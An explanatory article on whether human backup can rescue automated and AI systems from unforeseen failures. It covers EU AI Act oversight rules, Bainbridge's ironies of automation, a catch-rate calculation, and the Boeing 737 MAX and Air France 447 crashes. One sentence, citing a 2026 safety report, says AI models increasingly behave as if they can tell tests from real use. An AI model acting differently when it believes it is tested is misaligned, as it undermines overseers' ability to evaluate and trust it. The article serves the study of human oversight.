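# Human backup for AI in unforeseen situations, and whether it works

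## Why a person is paired with an AI, and what has to go right

*Human backup* is the practice of pairing a person with an automated system or an AI so that the person can handle situations its designers did not build it to handle. Examples include an airline pilot working with an autopilot, a safety driver in a self-driving test car, a physician who reads an AI's suggested diagnosis, and a programmer who approves each command before an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own) runs it. The practice is decades older than modern AI, and so is the doubt about whether the person saves the situation when the machine fails in a way nobody planned for.

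Such failures are *unforeseen failures*, meaning that the designers did not anticipate them, or the form they took, and so did not build a response. Engineers often know that a part can break but don't imagine the particular way it will. The person can respond with a *takeover*, the moment of assuming direct control from the automated system, or an *override*, a decision to reject or reverse what the system recommends or does. A physician who ignores a suggested diagnosis, for example, has overridden the software without taking control.

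### The case for having someone there

Designers write rules for situations they can imagine, or collect examples of ones that have already happened, but they cannot anticipate every situation their system will meet. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes algorithms as brittle for this reason: they may work well in conditions close to those of their development, but a small change of task or context can be enough to break them. Rare events are especially hard because training data contain few of them. People cope better with novelty. The paper gives the example of a kangaroo on the road at night, which a human driver would steer around without ever having seen one before. The reasoning behind pairing them is that the machine can do most of the work while the person handles the situations it cannot.

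More testing before release would reduce the number of situations that designers fail to foresee, but probably not to zero. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of leading AI systems in February 2026 as "jagged", meaning that a system could excel at a hard task and fail at a simpler one. It also reported that reliable safety testing had become harder, partly because models more often behave as if they can tell a test from real use. This makes it hard for designers to list even the failures that a good test would find.

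The safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take the argument furthest in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They hold that complex systems mostly function because people adapt, which makes up for flaws in the design and for what the designers failed to imagine. They also say that work as somebody imagined it always differs from work as people do it. They cite a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to go through an elaborate routine before every operation of plugging in cables, labelling channels, zeroing sensors and calling up a particular window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again each time.

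That is good evidence that people fill the gaps in a design. But the anaesthetic teams were doing the work themselves and had some time to prepare. Human backup usually requires the same ingenuity at short notice from someone who has been watching.

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a human involved in an automated decision, including justifying it to the people affected, protecting their dignity, slowing things down, preserving jobs and having somebody to blame. They call human backup the *resilience* role, in which the person is the backstop when the system malfunctions or breaks down. The backstop may take over the task, as when a pilot pulls an aircraft out of a dive that the autopilot began, or may simply stop the whole system. Lawmakers rarely state which of the nine reasons they have in mind, and Crootof and colleagues think this does real damage because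 nobody can then judge whether the person is doing any good. Being present is enough for someone whose role is to take the blame, but a backstop also has to act correctly, in what may be the worst conditions the system ever faces.

Their article includes one encouraging comparison. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, and a later audit found that 93 per cent of its purely automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. These were everyday errors rather than emergencies, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not measure what the reviewers added. It suggests that a person can catch many of a machine's mistakes but still miss a large number of them.

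Much of this thinking draws on a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control. The list assigned repetitive work to machines and improvising to people. Crootof and her co-authors call reliance on such lists a trap. They argue that even if the list is accurate, joining a person to a machine creates a new system with its own faults, and the person may get worse at improvising once the machine does the repetitive work.

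### What European law requires of the overseer

This rationale is now part of European Union law, in Article 14 of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026. Most of these systems are either AI in products already covered by EU safety law or AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the administration of justice and access to education.

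Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which is the argument from the remainder in legal form. The provider must hand over the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

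- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it, with a view to detecting and dealing with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The second item concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Overseers need only be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, which does not mean they will resist it. A related problem is *routine approval*, which is approving a system's requests out of habit, without examining them. Someone can know that they click "approve" too quickly and still do it on the fortieth request of the afternoon.

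The article sets no success rate or minimum reaction time for overseers. It mentions their competence and training only in a special rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily traits. Under that rule, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. There is also no settled way for an inspector to establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) described the standards meant to guide such testing as still under development.

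The duty does not apply yet, partly because standards are late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, reports that high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and national supervision. Systems already on the market when the obligations start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

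AI agents may fall outside Article 14 even after those dates. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also say the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for software meant to run largely without people.

### Bainbridge's objection

The classic objection to human backup is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer doesn't know how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that may have no planned support. These are mostly monitoring the automatic system and stepping in when it isn't working.

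An operator who steps in needs manual skill to steady the process and an understanding of the plant to find the fault. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how large an adjustment to make and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a novice when he takes over. If the readings start to swing, he will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last correction. This loss of ability through lack of practice is called *skill decay*, and researchers have looked for it in endoscopists in Poland after months of AI help.

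Operators' understanding of a process also fades. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice is mostly forgotten. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators could not be expected to have.

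There is also the matter of knowing what is going on right now. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency gets no such half-hour and has to act on a minimum of information. That person is *out of the loop*: he has lost track of what the system is doing because he watches it instead of doing the task. (Engineers sometimes use the same phrase for a system that runs with no person involved at all, which is a different thing.)

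Vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide the problem. If an automatic controller keeps compensating for a slow leak, the readings stay normal until the leak is too big to compensate for, and by then the plant is beyond control.

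Her harshest criticism is that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than he does, yet he has to judge whether they are right. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is not clear what he should accept.

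Training has a similar limit. Instructors cannot simulate unknown faults, so they can only teach general strategies and give people practice in solving problems with incomplete information. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Operators get less practice from ordinary work when a system rarely fails, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

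Her paper builds its argument from other people's studies, and parts of it apply more to control rooms than to AI. A plant operator's fine touch matters little to someone reading a recommendation on a screen. The claim about checking is too strong where a mistake shows in the result. For example, a passenger who could never have planned the route can still see that the car is heading for a wall. Her review also includes a study of pilots with mixed results. With the autopilot on, they reported planning less deeply when the problem was in the environment, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they did not also have to fly it by hand. She also grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

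Stepping in to rescue a task requires practice and awareness, which people gain by doing the task and mostly don't gain by watching someone or something else do it. Article 14 can require a provider to fit a stop button, but the provider cannot supply the practice the overseer needs.

### Five conditions for a rescue

A person can rescue a failing system only if five conditions are met. The person must notice the failure, understand it, have the skill to respond, have enough time, and have both the authority and the means to act.

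*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adopts a similar list from earlier work: an overseer needs adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. These requirements apply to oversight in general. In an emergency, the overseer must also notice the problem and have enough time to act. Someone with all four qualities can still be looking elsewhere or respond ten seconds too late, and Crootof and her co-authors point out that they may be in the toilet at the crucial moment.

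Automation bias and routine approval do harm by keeping people from noticing failures. The evidence of a failure may be in plain view, but the person discounts it because the machine has been right so often, or never looks because the last hundred requests were fine.

To understand a situation, people have to resolve any *surprise*, the mismatch between what they expect and what happens. Until they do, they can't respond appropriately, and may act quickly and competently on a situation that does not exist. Unforeseen failures are bound to make this mismatch hard to resolve because neither the manual nor the training describes them, and someone who is out of the loop starts with a more outdated understanding than the person who was doing the task.

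The person also needs the skill to take over, which can decay without practice. When a takeover becomes necessary, something is usually already wrong with the process, so the person has to take unusual actions. These require more than average skill, but the person may by then have less. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator if management would not take that idea seriously.

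She argued bluntly that the right response depends on how much time a failure allows. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes while somebody works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is usable. If it fails within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Between those extremes, thorough drilling can gain some time, provided the drills cover every category of failure, which nobody can promise for unforeseen failures.

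An overseer needs both the authority and the means to intervene, because neither is useful alone. An employer may punish overseers for using a working stop button, or may support stoppages but provide a button that doesn't do what the overseer thinks. Crootof and colleagues describe the case of the USS John McCain, a US Navy destroyer whose new navigation system was prone to errors. The captain sensibly put the system in manual mode, but he didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen realising. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman saw that the wrong one was steering. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer, and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

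Some overseers can only say "proceed" or "halt". Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring and think it is especially vulnerable to fatigue, automation bias and lack of courage. It also depends on being able to halt safely, which is possible with a benefits system that can wait until Monday but not with an aircraft in flight.

Most of these conditions are settled before the person starts work. The designer decides what the display shows, the employer decides how much practice people get, and together they determine how many seconds the person has to act once the alarm sounds. When human backup fails, the last person who could have acted is much easier to identify than the condition that was already missing.

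### Catches against wrong overrides

A small calculation with invented round numbers illustrates how the conditions combine. Measured rates exist only for particular jobs, such as approving an AI agent's commands.

Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 operations. The person certainly has the authority and means to act, and each of the other four conditions holds with probability 0.7. The chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. So in 1,000 operations the person catches about 0.24 failures and misses about 0.76. That means about three in four failures get through, even though the person is more likely than not to meet each condition.

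The same person will sometimes reject an operation that was correct. There are 999 correct operations for every failure, so even a very low rate of wrong overrides counts for a lot:

| Wrong overrides | Failures let through | New errors by the person | Total errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person present | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 correct operations | 0.76 | about 1.00 | about 1.76 |
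| 1 in 10,000 correct operations | 0.76 | about 0.10 | about 0.86 |

If the person wrongly overrides the machine once per 1,000 correct operations, the two together perform worse than the machine alone. At one wrong override per 10,000, they perform modestly better. The break-even point is about one in 4,200.

In general, write $p$ for the system's failure rate, $c$ for the chance that the person catches a failure, and $w$ for the chance that they wrongly override a correct operation. Human backup reduces the number of errors when

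$$pc > (1-p)w.$$

This counts every error as equally bad, which is often unfair to the person. If a wrong override causes a few minutes' delay and a missed failure kills someone, an overseer who overrides too readily is still well worth having. When a missed failure is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the break-even point moves to about one in 420. But wrongly taking over a moving vehicle can be as deadly as the failure the takeover was meant to prevent.

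The inequality also quantifies Bainbridge's irony about successful systems. If the machine improves until it fails only once in 100,000 operations and everything else stays the same, the person does more harm than good by wrongly overriding more than about one in 416,000 correct operations, again counting errors equally. The person would probably also get worse at spotting failures, because they would almost never see one.

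Multiplying the four 0.7s assumes that the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't affect whether the others do. Without that assumption, the answer could be anywhere from zero to 0.7. The person would catch 70 per cent of failures if the same 70 per cent satisfied all four conditions, but might catch none if the gaps fell in different places, because four separate 30 per cent gaps are enough to cover every case. In practice, the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A slow failure gives people time, which helps them to notice and understand it, while a fast and confusing one takes all of that away. An average catch rate can therefore be misleading, because the person may catch nearly all the slow failures and hardly any of the fast, confusing ones.

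A *shared failure*, whose cause defeats both the system and its human backup, lowers the catch rate more. For example, if one faulty sensor feeds both the automation and the person's display, the same reading misleads them both. If half of all failures are of this kind and the person catches none of them, the catch rate drops from 0.24 to 0.12. Adding people may not help either. Two overseers who judge independently, either of whom can block an operation, would together catch about 0.42 of failures, but they would also make nearly twice as many wrong overrides. If both are looking at the same misleading screen, the second may add only wrong overrides.

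The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 involved much of this. According to Crootof and colleagues, equipment failed, and the instruments then showed a valve as closed when it was open. No instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The staff acted on what they could see, and their actions uncovered the core.

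## Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the assumed remedy

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. Both times, a single faulty sensor caused flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered that the software might activate when it shouldn't, and its documented remedy was for the pilots to step in. The case is unusually well documented because aircraft certification requires manufacturers to state what they expect crews to do.

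### What the software did

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, investigated the first crash. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing needed MCAS partly so that the MAX would handle like its predecessor and pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

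MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser throughout a flight, which is called *trimming*, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They do this with a switch on the control wheel. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was too high. It then moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which pushed the nose down. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switch, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot let go.

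The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. The stabiliser could travel 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full movements without correction were enough to take it to its limit.

### How the pilots entered the safety assessment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has manufacturers sort possible malfunctions into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The class determines how rare the malfunction has to be and how closely the manufacturer must analyse it. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which means it might reduce control or increase workload.

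That rating depended on the crew. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), report ASR-19-01 of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines the reasoning. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the malfunction and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column. If the nose-down trim continued, they would recognise a *runaway stabiliser*, meaning one that keeps moving without a command, and follow a memorised procedure, flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor and then trimming by turning a wheel by hand.

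These assumptions followed FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. KNKT puts the expected response time at three seconds, while congressional investigators put it at four. The difference may be the one second that some of the guidance allows for noticing a fault before the reaction time starts.

Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but the NTSB found that the tests did not simulate any of the faults that could cause that movement. One such fault, a bad angle-of-attack reading, also sets off the *stick shaker*, a device that rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. The bad reading also makes the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which triggers more warnings. The test pilots faced none of these warnings, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not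 adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses.

Boeing did not properly assess repeated activations either. KNKT found that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because the crew would trim each one out. This assumed the crew response that the assessment was supposed to check. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The company told investigators that pilots had reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its rating unchanged, but KNKT found that no simulator test had let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees.

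In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software, and found the condition "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, made the result public. Six internal reports mentioned it over several years, according to CBS News, but Boeing never told the FAA or the airlines. The committee's staff acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Business Jet Traveler, that Boeing had no legal duty to do so. Boeing also did not change the design or the training in response, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

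This was one pilot in one session, so it is weak evidence about the average. But test pilots usually know more about an aircraft than airline pilots do, and the extra seconds matter a great deal. By KNKT's figures, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so it needed a little over nine seconds to move it the 2.5 degrees allowed by the final design. A pilot who trimmed on schedule, at three seconds, would face about a third of that movement, while one who took ten seconds would face all of it.

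### Three flights with a bad sensor

The fault occurred on three flights, and the NTSB found that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor above right sensor by | about 21° | about 21° | about 59° |
| Pilots in the cockpit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Information about MCAS | none | none | written instructions |
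| Use of cutout switches | after 12 activations | never | after the second activation |
| Deaths | 0 | 189 | 157 |

Both Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. An engineer in Bali had just replaced its left sensor, but the replacement was misaligned, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain of the 28 October flight had talked to the engineer about the new sensor before departure. When the stick shaker went off at take-off, he compared the instruments, worked out that his own were wrong, and gave control to the first officer.

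An off-duty 737 MAX first officer was travelling in the spare cockpit seat. He told the captain, who was looking down to get the checklist, that the aircraft was diving. The on-duty first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain saw that the trim was moving by itself, treated it as a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find this solution.

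The three pilots had done what human backup is supposed to do, even though nobody had told them the system existed. The captain diagnosed the problem, but the off-duty pilot noticed the dive while the captain was looking elsewhere. No one can know whether the other two would have managed without him.

The off-duty pilot had raised the question of turning back, but the captain flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active because none of his checklists told him to land. In the aircraft's log he reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and one warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta worked on the air-pressure lines that feed the airspeed and altitude instruments and released the aircraft, so the next crew faced the same fault without being told how the previous crew had handled it.

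The cockpit recorder of Lion Air 610 picked up no discussion of the earlier problems. At first the captain countered MCAS with the trim switch. The system trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and for most of that time he trimmed back far enough to hold his altitude. Earlier, extending the flaps had stopped MCAS for almost two minutes, but nobody aboard could have known that the flaps were the reason, and the crew retracted them again.

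Meanwhile the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it while answering air traffic control, which gave the flight eight changes of heading. He was not watching the captain's hands, and the captain said nothing about the constant trimming when he handed over control. The first officer answered an eight-second nose-down movement with one second of trim, and his later inputs were also too short. He ended up pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the certification limit of 75. The recording stopped one minute after he took over.

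Nine days after that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Regulators in other countries, including Ethiopia, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines distributed Boeing's instructions.

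The crew of Ethiopian 302 found the cutout switches much faster than the 28 October crew had. Their left sensor had failed just after take-off, most likely because a bird hit it, as the NTSB later argued. The captain partly trimmed back the first MCAS movement and countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew switched off the stabiliser motor. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but didn't reverse the earlier movement. To do that the crew had only the hand wheel, which they found was not working, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived.

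### Would better-trained crews have coped?

Some evidence suggests that pilots could have handled the failure. In comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB said that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. Years before the Lion Air crash, instructors had noted the first officer's trouble with aircraft handling and procedures, and had written that the captain's teamwork needed to improve. KNKT counts these weaknesses among the factors that contributed to the crash. The 28 October crew landed safely even though they had never heard of MCAS.

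According to KNKT, the fault did not look like the one in the drill. A runaway stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped, let the pilot trim back, and started again after five seconds. The stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning, which is one of the cues pilots would use. Training for pilots moving to the MAX did not include practising the runaway procedure again. A message was also supposed to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error made it appear only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 80 per cent of the fleet lacked.

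The captain of Lion Air 610 first reacted promptly and sensibly. He pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, well within the three seconds Boeing allowed. Pulling the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled that function whenever MCAS was operating, so the trim kept running.

Investigators still disagree about how much weight the crews' actions deserve. Ethiopia's final report named only MCAS as the probable cause, and the American and French agencies published separate comments, a highly unusual step, as Flightradar24 reported. The NTSB called Ethiopia's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to airlines four months before the crash. ASR-19-01 deals with what Boeing was entitled to expect of the accident pilots, and the NTSB's chairman stressed in AVweb's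 *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* that it does not analyse their actions.

That seems the right question for a designer. A very good crew probably would have saved either aircraft, but the manufacturer can't choose who is flying when the sensor fails. The certification rules therefore require that a pilot be able to counter failures without exceptional skill. The most successful of the three crews had an extra pilot and still took minutes to do what Boeing expected a crew to do in seconds.

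### What Boeing foresaw

Boeing foresaw that MCAS might activate when it should not. In a separate analysis, it considered wrong angle-of-attack readings and judged that the effect would be hazardous until the crew recognised the problem. It did not foresee how the two failures would appear together to the pilots, who would face a stall warning, conflicting instruments and a nose that kept dropping, with no message naming the cause.

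KNKT thinks Boeing should have done better, since 737s had 25 stick shaker activations around take-off in 17 years, mostly because of the angle-of-attack sensors. It believes the erroneous MCAS activations startled the crews. The NTSB saw a similarity to Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its crew failed to connect a series of failure messages with their cause.

### How much credit a designer may claim for a person

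A designer claims *safety credit* for a person when the system is allowed to be less reliable because somebody will step in. A "major" malfunction may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million, so confidence in the pilots made the requirement a hundred times looser. KNKT estimated that sensors on the MAX had failed about once in a million hours, which is acceptable for a major malfunction but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. The rate across the whole 737 fleet was lower, at roughly one event in 10 million hours, so relying on a single sensor was less reckless than it sounds if the consequences were no worse than hazardous.

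KNKT points out that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even though the crew often has to deal with the failure. This in effect assumes that the crew makes no mistakes.

Regulators usually want a malfunction that would destroy an aircraft to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. If the sensor fails once in a million hours, meeting that target means crews can lose the aircraft in at most one in 1,000 of those failures. By a rough calculation, the chance of losing two or more aircraft in three such failures would then be about three in a million. With the better sensor record, crews can fail once in 100 times, and the chance rises only to about three in 10,000. Three flights, two of which shared an aircraft and a fault, are too few to measure how often crews fail, but they make both rates very hard to believe.

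The rating, which assumed that pilots would cope, also let Boeing avoid some safety analysis. Boeing did not have to trace the effects of each component's failure, or work backwards from an unwanted activation to its possible causes, because only hazardous and catastrophic malfunctions required that. KNKT says that tracing the effects of each failure would have been able to identify the dependence on one sensor.

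Boeing and the FAA both suggested after the crashes that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed.

### What regulators changed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. When the FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, the agency required new software that compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once for each high reading, and never trims further than a pilot can counter with the column. It also required pilots to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had designed MCAS partly to avoid. The crew must still deal with a malfunction, but they have much less to do.

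Changing how designers rely on people takes longer. In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that Boeing and every other maker of large airliners certified in the United States consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Where pilots might respond differently, the manufacturer should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, write those methods into its rules, and require cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The FAA and the industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that the methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like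 MCAS to the FAA.

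## Air France 447: control handed back without warning

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The automation disconnected, rather than working against the pilots as the software did on the 737 MAX, and two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The fullest account of what the recorders held is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

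### From disconnection to impact

An airliner measures its airspeed with *Pitot probes*, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Flight 447's A330 had three, and ice crystals most likely blocked them all briefly. The computers detected that the speed readings had become inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic throttle soon followed. The computers also dropped the protection that normally prevents an A330 from *stalling*. A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes so high that it loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

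The captain had left for his rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot flying the aircraft had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring him had 6,547. BEA does not sort the events by the five conditions for a rescue, but they fit fairly well:

| Time since disconnection | What happened | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects with an alarm, and the copilot takes the controls | None yet |
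| First seconds | He pulls the nose up, and the aircraft starts to climb steeply | Skill |
| 0:11 | The monitoring copilot says "we've lost the speeds", but neither calls for the procedure | Understanding |
| 0:46 | The main stall warning begins, and the flying copilot adds full thrust and pulls the nose up further | Understanding, perhaps noticing |
| 1:37 | The captain returns to an aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | Time |
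| 4:12 | The ground proximity warning sounds | Time |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The crew noticed straight away that the autopilot had disconnected, but the cause was much less conspicuous. Several computers had detected the bad speed readings, yet the crew received no message about them. Instead, the screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle and of the stall protection. The monitoring copilot read some of these out but could not connect them. Meanwhile, an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

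The first serious mistake was pulling back on the stick. In cruise at that height, the wing is only about 1.5 degrees short of the angle that sets off the stall warning, so a pilot has to be gentle. The flying copilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so he had never had the chance to learn this skill, rather than having lost it through lack of practice.

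According to a BEA simulation of roughly the first 50 seconds, if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. This would not have stayed safe for long, because the thrust was a little too low for level flight. But the crew needed only time, because the left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right one for at most 61. By the time all three were working again, the aircraft had stalled.

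The crew mostly had the authority and means to intervene. The engines and control surfaces responded correctly throughout. But an A330 pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his sidestick. The monitoring copilot told his colleague several times to descend but could not readily check how hard he was still pulling back. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring copilot took control. The flying copilot took it back almost at once, and neither announced the change properly. The captain had also left the cockpit without clearly saying which of them was in charge.

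### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning first sounded within five seconds of the disconnection, but only in two fragments of less than a second each, because the blocked probes had disrupted the calculation that triggers it. The monitoring copilot asked "What is that?", and BEA thinks he probably dismissed the warning as irrelevant. It would have made no sense to him if he believed that the stall protection was still working.

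The main stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. It stopped around the time the captain came in, although the stall was far worse by then. By design, the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. This prevents false alarms on the ground, among other things, but in a deep stall it silenced the warning while the plane was still stalled.

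When the flying copilot later pushed the nose down, correctly, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped. A pilot who trusted the alarm would have concluded that pushing caused the stall and pulling cured it. BEA doubts that this decided the outcome. After the captain returned, the angle of attack never fell below 35 degrees, and even a determined crew that understood the situation might not have recovered. But the alarm certainly made the captain's task harder, since he had missed the climb and heard only a warning that kept starting and stopping.

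The *flight director*, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, made matters worse. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times as the speed readings changed. Shortly before the main stall warning, they reappeared with guidance to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. BEA considers it likely that the flying copilot tried to follow them. The official procedure for unreliable airspeed includes turning the flight director off, but this only helps if the crew realize they need the procedure.

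### Thirteen crews that kept control

BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew kept control. The planes' altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents.

That is weaker evidence for human backup than it looks, because BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the procedure, which is to switch off the automatic systems and set a fixed nose angle and thrust. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. The crews got through because they made moderate control inputs until the ice cleared, which it usually does within a minute or two.

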